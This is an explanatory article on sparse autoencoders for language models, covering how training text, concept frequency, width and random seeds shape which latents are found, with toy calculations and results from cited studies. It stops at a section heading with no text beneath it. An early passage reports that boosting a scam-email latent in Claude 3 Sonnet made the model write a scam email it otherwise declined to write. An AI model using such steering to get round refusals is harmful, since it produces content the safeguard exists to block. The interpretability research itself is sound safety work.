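# How training data shapes the concepts that sparse autoencoders find

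## What a sparse autoencoder is and which data it depends on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The SAE rebuilds each activation from a few units, called latents, out of a set that may number in the millions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and scam emails. When they set the scam-email latent to ten times its maximum value,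 the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise declined to write.

The completeness of such a set matters for safety work, because a researcher who finds no latent for a concept such as biological weapons may conclude that the model lacks it. The model may still have the concept, and the researcher may have missed it because of the text the SAE was trained on or the way they searched.

A latent is a unit of the SAE, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. A feature is a direction that the model itself uses to represent something. A latent is at best an estimate of a feature, and how good an estimate is disputed. A concept is a property that people can name and check for in a text, such as "mentions a chemical element". Much of the literature conflates these terms. Templeton and colleagues call their latents features, while *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to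 Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any single number in a layer's output and reserves "concept" for what a plain-language description refers to.

### More features than neurons

Neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's output, are the obvious units to study in a network, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A common explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The layer's output, or activation, is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 1,000 dimensions holds at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so once features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap. A reading along one of these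 directions is then also affected by features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference.

Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token. In the smallest case, a network stores two features in a single number $h$ by adding the strength of feature A and subtracting the strength of feature B. If A is present at strength 3 and B is absent, then $h = 3$, and a decoder that reads A as the positive part of $h$ and B as the negative part gets both right. It fails only when A and B occur together, which is unlikely if both are rare. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

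In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assumed that each activation $x_i$ is a sum $\sum_j a_{i,j}\, g_j$, where the $g_j$ are the network's unknown features and most of the coefficients $a_{i,j}$ are zero. They trained an SAE to recover these features, hoping that every $g_j$ would have a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. SAE latents do not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with the latent's above 0.3.

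### One pass through an SAE

For an activation $x$ made of $d$ numbers, an SAE of width $n$ (the number of its latents) computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The equation for $z$ is the encoder. It takes a weighted sum of the activation for each latent, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function), which leaves a list $z$ of latent strengths. The equation for $\hat{x}$ is the decoder. It multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss

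$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\right],$$

where the average runs over the tokens of the SAE's training text. The squared error rewards a close copy of the activation. The other term is a penalty on total latent strength, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. There is a loophole here: training could halve a latent's strength, double the length of its direction and so cut the penalty with no change in the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues closed it by holding all directions to a fixed length, Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of the latent's direction.

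In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for "chemical element", (0, 1) for "cooking" and (0.6, −0.8) for "jewellery". The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with biases of −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0, and the decoder has no biases. If the model produces the activation (2, 0.5) on the word "tellurium", the weighted sums are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.8. Adding the biases gives 1.8, 0 and −0.2, so only the chemical-element latent fires, at 1.8, and the reconstruction is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.18, and the loss on this token is 0.47.

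Without the biases, all three latents would fire. The jewellery latent would activate at 0.8 only because its direction overlaps with that of "chemical element", the reconstruction would be (2.48, −0.14), and the loss would rise to 0.97.

The penalty pulls every strength towards zero, which is why the toy SAE gave 1.8 instead of 2.0. To avoid this, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ and no biases, the toy SAE keeps the chemical-element latent at its full 2.0 and the squared error falls to 0.25. TopK uses the same number of latents for a full stop as for a dense technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that lets the number vary from token to token, and in practice it uses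 fewer latents where the activation holds little information.

### How researchers measure the fit

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300 in all three.

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE's reconstructions match the original activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, and the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations reached at least 65%.

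Loss recovered asks how well the model still predicts text when its own activation gives way to the SAE's reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. If those were 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the SAE would have recovered 95% of the loss. The figure flatters, because zeroing a layer wrecks the model and almost anything does better. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% on GPT-4 by this formula, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

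None of these numbers shows that the latents are good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each, yet reveal nothing about their structure. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which used artificial data with known features, the type of SAE that explained the most variance recovered those features poorly.

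The measures are also averages over a sample of text. If "tellurium" makes up one token in a million of that sample, an SAE that fails on it completely may lose only about a millionth of its explained variance.

### Four bodies of text

A claim such as "this SAE has a latent for tellurium" depends on four bodies of text, which papers do not always distinguish. The right-hand column lists their counterparts in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

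| Text | Its use | In Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training text | The model learns from it | Pretraining text, then chat-format data for fine-tuning |
| SAE's training text | The model reads it, and the SAE trains on the resulting activations | Text similar to parts of the pretraining data, with no chat-format data |
| Search text | Researchers look through it for the passages where a latent fires most strongly | The SAE's training text again, with the top 20 passages for each latent |
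| Labelled set | Researchers use examples of known concepts to name latents or score them | Prompts that each name one concept, with a human judging the match |

Tellurium, a rare element, can drop out at any of these points.

If the model's training text hardly mentions tellurium, the model may have no feature for the element, in which case no SAE can recover one. An SAE trained on the model's activations on chemistry papers may still learn a latent that fires on "tellurium", even if the model has learned almost nothing about the element, because the word appears often in those papers and its activations encode at least its spelling and context.

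An SAE can also lack a latent for an element that the model knows, if the SAE's training text rarely mentions it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest SAE. Chemical elements that were common in a stand-in for the SAE's training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones did not. Because the SAE's training text closely resembled the model's, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. The subject matter of the training text also affects which concepts the SAE finds. Peng and colleagues list protests, cats and the film industry among the concepts from SAEs trained on news headlines, and the national debt, postal reform and North Dakota among those from SAEs trained on speeches in the US Congress. However, a missing latent need not mean that the reconstruction has lost the information,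 because several broader latents can jointly identify a concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City.

Even if the SAE has a tellurium latent, that latent will seem dead if the search text never mentions the element. Researchers call a latent dead when it never, or almost never, fires. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the latents in their widest SAE were dead by this definition. A latent that fires only on a word found once in a billion tokens would be expected to fire 0.01 times in such a sample, so it would almost certainly count as dead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports how much the count depends on the text. The team ran an SAE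 with 131,000 latents, trained for Google's model Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a web-based collection, in stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. The figure was 1% on the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data. It was 5% on RedPajama in stretches of 1,024 tokens, so some latents had seemed dead only because the stretches were too short.

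The search text also supplies the passages for automated interpretation, the usual way of naming latents when there are too many for people to read. Software first runs the model and the SAE over the text and records where each latent fires. A language model, the explainer, then reads a selection of those passages and writes a short description. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. A scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths at each token. In "detection" the scorer only predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given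 only the strongest examples tends to write precise descriptions that miss the rest of what the latent responds to. For example, a tellurium latent whose strongest passages all concern solar panels could be named "solar panels". They also found that examples drawn evenly from all levels of strength can lead to descriptions too broad to mean much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices in this procedure, chiefly the text and the random draw of passages, together shifted scores more than the design of the SAE did.

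Labelled sets work in the opposite direction, starting from a known concept and finding the latent that best matches it. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average strength on texts with and without the concept, pick the latents with the largest difference and train a simple classifier on them. These tests can only detect latents for concepts that somebody chose to label. Sets about language, sentiment or profession would not reveal a latent for tellurium, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The examples in a set also matter. If the label is "chemical element" but the examples are all iron, copper and gold, the best match may be a latent for metals, which would then be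 wrongly named "chemical element".

The judge's standard can also determine whether a concept counts as having its own latent. To check this, Templeton and colleagues took the five latents that fired most strongly on a prompt naming the concept, had a model describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled the concept out. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a latent for Feynman, but with "especially" in place of "such as", it just barely did. By the same rule, a latent described as "rare elements such as tellurium" would not count as a latent for tellurium.

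## How often a concept appears and whether it gets its own latent

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and the model it is trained on may have far more features, so some concepts don't get their own latent. Whether a concept gets one depends largely on how often it appears in the training data, because training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and a latent for a common concept helps on more tokens than a latent for a rare one.

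### The value of one latent

Suppose that every concept has its own direction in activation space, that all these directions are perpendicular, and that concepts appear independently of one another. One of them appears on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$. If a latent fires at strength $z$ whenever the concept is present, and stays at zero otherwise, then each token with the concept adds

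$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and its value there is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, $z$ is zero and the loss is $a^2$. The latent therefore saves

$$a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

on each token with the concept, or $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$ averaged over all tokens. If $a$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the best $z$ is zero and a latent saves nothing, however common the concept is.

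Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared errors of different concepts add up, and so do the savings in loss from covering them. An SAE with $n$ latents reaches its lowest loss by covering the $n$ concepts with the largest savings. The table shows four invented cases with $\lambda = 0.4$.

| Concept | Tokens with the concept, per million | Strength $a$ | Saving per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
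| Full stop | 50,000 | 1.2 | 50,000 |
| Iron | 100 | 2.2 | 400 |
| Polite tone | 10,000 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Tellurium | 1 | 4.2 | 16 |

When there is room for only three latents, tellurium doesn't get one, although it has the strongest activation of the four concepts. Polite tone is a hundred times as common as iron but ranks below it, because its strength is barely above $\lambda/2$. If the training text mentioned tellurium seven times as often, its saving would rise to 112 and it would displace polite tone, even though the model would be the same.

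For TopK SAEs, which have no penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and the saving becomes $pa^2$, as long as no token contains more than $k$ concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works through a simpler version in which every feature has strength 1 and a latent reconstructs it perfectly. A latent then saves $p(1 - \lambda)$, and the best SAE of width $N$ has a latent for each of the $N$ most frequent features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law like the ones researchers have measured when they make real SAEs wider.

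### Slow learning of rare concepts

The toy case concerns the best possible SAE of a given width. A real training run may stop before reaching it, and rare concepts are the most likely to be left unfinished. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active, so the same error shrinks more slowly for a rarer feature. If frequencies fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ over $K$ features, plain gradient descent takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. For a million features with $\alpha = 1$, that is at least a million times as long. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, rescales its steps, which lowers this minimum to $K^{\alpha/2}$, or a thousand in this example. Both results assume that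 the latents' activity stays fixed while their directions change, which is not the case in real training.

Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, an SAE variant whose learning rule divides out each feature's frequency. They compared it with standard SAEs on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 known features, and BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any of the others. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents can't explain why the standard SAEs missed some. BeFOND also computes latent strengths through repeated updates instead of one pass through an encoder, so the learning rule may not be the only reason it did better.

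The team also trained BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. With 524,000 latents, it matched Google's published SAEs for that model on a test of detecting labelled concepts with a single latent. It needed about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's SAEs. But a concept seen once per million tokens would have appeared only about six times in 6 million tokens, so BeFOND probably matched them on much more common concepts.

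Reconstruction error is averaged over tokens, so it has the same bias towards common features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) instead proposes computing a relative error for each feature, using only the samples where that feature is active, and then averaging over features. In a toy model with 16 dimensions and unequal feature frequencies, this measure tracked how consistently separate training runs found the same directions, but ordinary squared error did not. The measure requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model.

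### Overlapping and combined concepts

Real feature directions are not perpendicular, so an existing latent can reduce the value of adding a new one. Suppose the direction for tellurium has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an existing latent. If that latent also fires on tellurium, it can remove 0.6², or 36%, of the squared error. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a dedicated latent would then remove only the remaining 64%.

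When the directions of two concepts overlap, the best solution can be a latent that blends them. Suppose two concepts have the same strength and frequency, never appear together, and have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and only one latent is available for both. A latent that points along one concept removes all of the error on that concept and 36% on the other, for a total of 1.36 out of a possible 2. A latent that points midway between them removes 80% of the error on each, for a total of 1.6. The blend has the lower loss, although it corresponds to neither concept.

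*SynthSAEBench* recreates this shortage on a larger scale. In its standard set-up, SAEs with 4,096 latents train on data with 16,384 features whose directions overlap and whose frequencies differ. The paper attributes part of the SAEs' poor results to latents that encode mixtures of features. It measures how well each latent detects its closest feature using the F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the most frequent features. Even the rarest feature is meant to fire about once in 2,000 samples, far more often than most words occur in ordinary text, so the benchmark provides little evidence about concepts as rare as tellurium.

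The toy formula also ignores that several broader latents can express a concept together, as in the New York City example. If latents for "chemical element" and "solar-panel material" already remove 90% of the squared error on tellurium, a dedicated latent removes only a tenth as much error as the formula gives. Tellurium would then have to be ten times as common for its own latent to reduce error as much as one for a concept that no broader latents cover. So two equally common concepts can differ in whether they get their own latents, depending on how well broader latents already cover them.

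### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured how coverage depends on frequency in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They selected concepts with one-word names that had few other meanings and ranged from common to rare.

The team tested each concept the same way as Richard Feynman, using a prompt that ended in the concept's name and having a person judge the result. To estimate frequency, they counted how often the name occurred, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAEs' training text.

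In all four categories, wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to get a latent was roughly the same across categories. The team defined this threshold as the frequency above which an SAE was more likely than not to have a latent for the concept. In each SAE, the threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table gives that quotient for each SAE, calculated from the published shares of dead latents.

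| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | about 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. The shared curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of frequency, so a concept just above the threshold may still lack a latent, and a concept below it may have one. By extrapolation, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens. If a concept must also occur a fixed number of times in the training text before an SAE learns a latent for it, the text has to grow in proportion to the number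 of latents. If that number were 1,000, learning a latent for the once-per-billion concept would take a trillion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, the observation that the $n$-th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. Combined with the toy case, this gives part of the rule. If the frequencies are $C/n$ and an SAE covers the $N$ most common concepts, its threshold is $C/N$, which is inversely proportional to its width. The law does not explain why $C$ should be close to 1, which would mean that the most common concept is present on nearly every token.

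About 40% of London boroughs had no latent in the widest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many boroughs. The team took this as a sign that the model has many more features than the SAE had found, and that wider SAEs might find them. But the SAE might also represent the missing boroughs as combinations of broader latents, or the model might represent them mainly outside the middle layer, the only one the team studied.

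The threshold is less exact than the curves suggest because the concept counts are imprecise. A search for a name between two spaces misses every mention followed by a comma or full stop, and it counts the verb "lead" as the metal. It also covers only one spelling in one language, whereas a latent may also respond to translations and paraphrases. The constant in the rule could therefore be off by a factor of two or more, even if the inverse relation with width holds.

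The number of alive latents depends on training. The widest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many alive. Lack of varied data is one possible cause of dead latents. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the training method also causes them. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, a latent whose weighted sum falls below zero on every input receives no update from the loss and can stay dead permanently. They tested this on artificial data whose 1,024 feature directions overlapped heavily. At typical settings, more than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died, compared with about 41% in a design with a more stable penalty. None of these SAEs used the standard techniques for reviving dead latents, so the 95% figure overstates the problem in current practice. The results still show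 that two SAEs with the same width and data can have very different numbers of alive latents, and therefore different thresholds.

### Adding specialist text to the mix

The one-over-width rule gives a rough idea of how much a change in the training mix matters. Suppose that a concept appears once per million tokens in general text and once per thousand in a specialist collection, and that the collection makes up 1% of the mix. Its overall frequency is

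$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The concept is now about eleven times as frequent, and about ten in every eleven mentions come from the specialist 1%. By the rule, an SAE would need about 90,000 alive latents for an even chance of including it, down from a million. If the specialist share is $s$ and the concept's frequency is $f_0$ in general text and $f_1$ in specialist text, its new frequency is $(1 - s)f_0 + s f_1$. The table applies this formula to other shares. The last column is for a concept that is just as rare in general text but never appears in the specialist collection.

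| Specialist share | Specialist concept, per million tokens | Alive latents needed | Alive latents needed for the other concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 91,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 10% | 101 | 9,900 | 1,111,000 |
| 50% | 501 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |

Adding a small share of specialist text to an SAE's training mix makes a specialist concept much more likely to get its own latent, while making other concepts only slightly rarer. An SAE can therefore have a detailed set of latents for a subject that takes up very little of its training text. The number of latents for a subject partly reflects the training mix, so a large number doesn't by itself show that the subject is prominent in the model.

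The calculation covers one concept, but a specialist collection makes many related concepts more common. If a 1% share of chemistry papers lifted 20,000 chemistry concepts above the threshold in an SAE with a million alive latents, there would be no spare latents for them. Up to 20,000 other concepts would lose theirs, most likely those that had only just cleared the threshold. The threshold would rise, so the figure of 90,000 is too low if the collection makes many more concepts common. Templeton and colleagues also derived the rule from text that resembled the model's pretraining data, and it may not hold for a very different mix. Changing the mix while keeping the model the same would test this directly.

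### Common concepts with many shades

Some concepts may take up more than one latent because they vary in ways that a single direction cannot capture. The hue of a colour, for example, could lie on a circle in activation space. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and each latent fired on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

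A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so each one used for a variation of a common feature is unavailable for a rare concept. Suppose a common feature with many variations appears on one token in ten, and one more latent would lower the loss by just 0.0001 each time it appears. That latent would reduce the average loss per token by 0.00001. If a rare concept appears once per million tokens, a latent that lowers the loss by 1 each time would reduce the average by only 0.000001, a tenth as much. In this case, the autoencoder minimizes its loss by dividing the common feature more finely and leaving out the rare concept.

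Michaud and colleagues assumed that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. With a small $\beta$, extra latents keep reducing the loss for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, which describes how fast feature frequencies fall, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the SAE's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as wide covers only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed a single latent each. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

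Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, and the study's best evidence suggests they don't. SAEs used thousands of latents on hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength and $\beta$ was about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. But when Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it does in real models, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Such a feature would use only a few latents and leave the rest free.

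The team also searched Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for latents with almost identical directions. An SAE that divides a low-dimensional feature finely should have many of these, but the team found only a few. In one of the SAEs, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. SAEs for an image model had more near-identical pairs, though some of those may be duplicates.

The Claude 3 Sonnet study cannot settle the question either. In the team's model, the frequency threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when coverage keeps pace with width and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when it does not. A threshold close to $1/N$ fits the first case if frequencies follow Zipf's law, which makes $\alpha$ nearly zero, or the second if adding latents to common features keeps helping for a long time, which makes $\beta$ nearly zero.

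### Short word sequences

The most frequent patterns in an SAE's training data are often single words and short phrases rather than concepts in the usual sense. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) attributes this to the way a language model computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it. The first word of every training passage therefore yields an activation with no context. When passages start with the same common word, this activation repeats, whereas long passages hardly ever do. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, some short sequences occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length.

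Short sequences matter partly because longer contexts usually change the activations little. Dooms and Wilhelm cut the context of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, down to the last few tokens and compared the resulting activations with the originals. Three tokens were generally enough for a close match, even in later layers. An SAE can therefore remove much of its reconstruction error by learning the activations that common words and phrases produce.

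The pair found signs of this in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. The more common a word was, the smaller the SAE's reconstruction error on it and the fewer latents fired. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Among the first 21 latents in one layer, they found several that respond to one word each, including "told", "example" and "recipe".

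Their remedy is a lookup table that adds a separate learned vector for each token to the decoder's output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t),$$

where $t$ is the current token. In terms of the toy case, the table removes most of the error that a latent for a single word could have saved, which leaves the latents free for patterns that depend on context. SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents fired on any single word. In a blind comparison of 20 latents per SAE, the average complexity score of a TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1, for single words, to 5, for deep meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm call that comparison preliminary because of its size. They ran most of the tests on GPT-2 small, although the table also improved predictions in a short trial on a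 model with 1.4 billion parameters.

A latent for a single word is not necessarily an artefact, since a model must represent the words in its input, but such latents complicate the one-over-width rule. Templeton and colleagues searched for each concept with a prompt that ended in its name and measured how often that name occurs. A latent that responds only to the word "tellurium" could pass this test as easily as one that responds to the element however a text refers to it. Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly do more than match words. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The coverage study did not check how many of the latents for elements, cities, animals and foods respond to more than the word, so part of the rule may concern how often a word must appear in the training data before an SAE learns a latent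 for it.

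## How the amount and diversity of training activations affect which features recur

How often a concept appears in the training text helps predict whether an SAE has a latent for it, but a second SAE trained on the same model may learn different latents. A latent that appears in only one training run may reflect chance more than the model, so researchers train several SAEs and check which latents recur. More data, or more varied data, could make latents recur more often. But SAEs trained on identical data already differ considerably, so researchers can attribute a difference to the data only if it exceeds this baseline.

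### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,051 in another. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires pairing their latents first. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

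Suppose latent A1 in one SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with latent B1 in another SAE and 0.6 with latent B2, while A2 in the first SAE has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.4, so the algorithm returns the second pairing, even though A1 is not paired with its closest match.

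Each latent has both encoder weights and a decoder direction, and Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm separately on each. They count a latent as shared if both runs pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but it is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

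Some studies use a looser rule that compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports such a measure alongside the stricter count of shared latents. The choice between one-to-one and nearest matching makes little difference in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods produced sets of matched latents that were about 98% the same. Percentages from different studies are still hard to compare, because some measure agreement between two SAEs and others among dozens.

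### Different latents from identical data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, and they differed only in their seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

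Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired, yet the latent matched to it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So an SAE may lack a latent for tellurium because of its starting weights, and another SAE trained on the same text could have one.

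The overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose made the SAEs wider or let more latents fire on each token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

To find out which latents fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, each on a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 8% to 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

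The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and many responded to spelling. One fired on words starting with "Tor", whereas a stable latent fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Switching off a random group of unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

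However, firing frequency only weakly predicts which latents recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) tested how well measurements on a single SAE predict stability. Given one stable and one unstable latent, firing frequency alone identified the stable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single predictor was the similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which was right 82% of the time. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

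Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable latents vary between SAEs, as a group they occupy much the same part of activation space in every SAE. This part has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupy. If a model has twenty features whose directions all lie in one plane, a few latents pointing in various directions within the plane can reconstruct any combination of these features, and many different sets of latents work about equally well. The team tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE. The test shows that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable latents, though real ones may have other causes too.

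Identical starting weights can create agreement that looks like evidence of a real feature. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the reported stability of the archetypal SAE to the starting weights its runs shared. They also made SAEs with different seeds more alike, without changing the data, by tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction so that the inner product of the two was always 1.

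### From 5 million to 500 million activations

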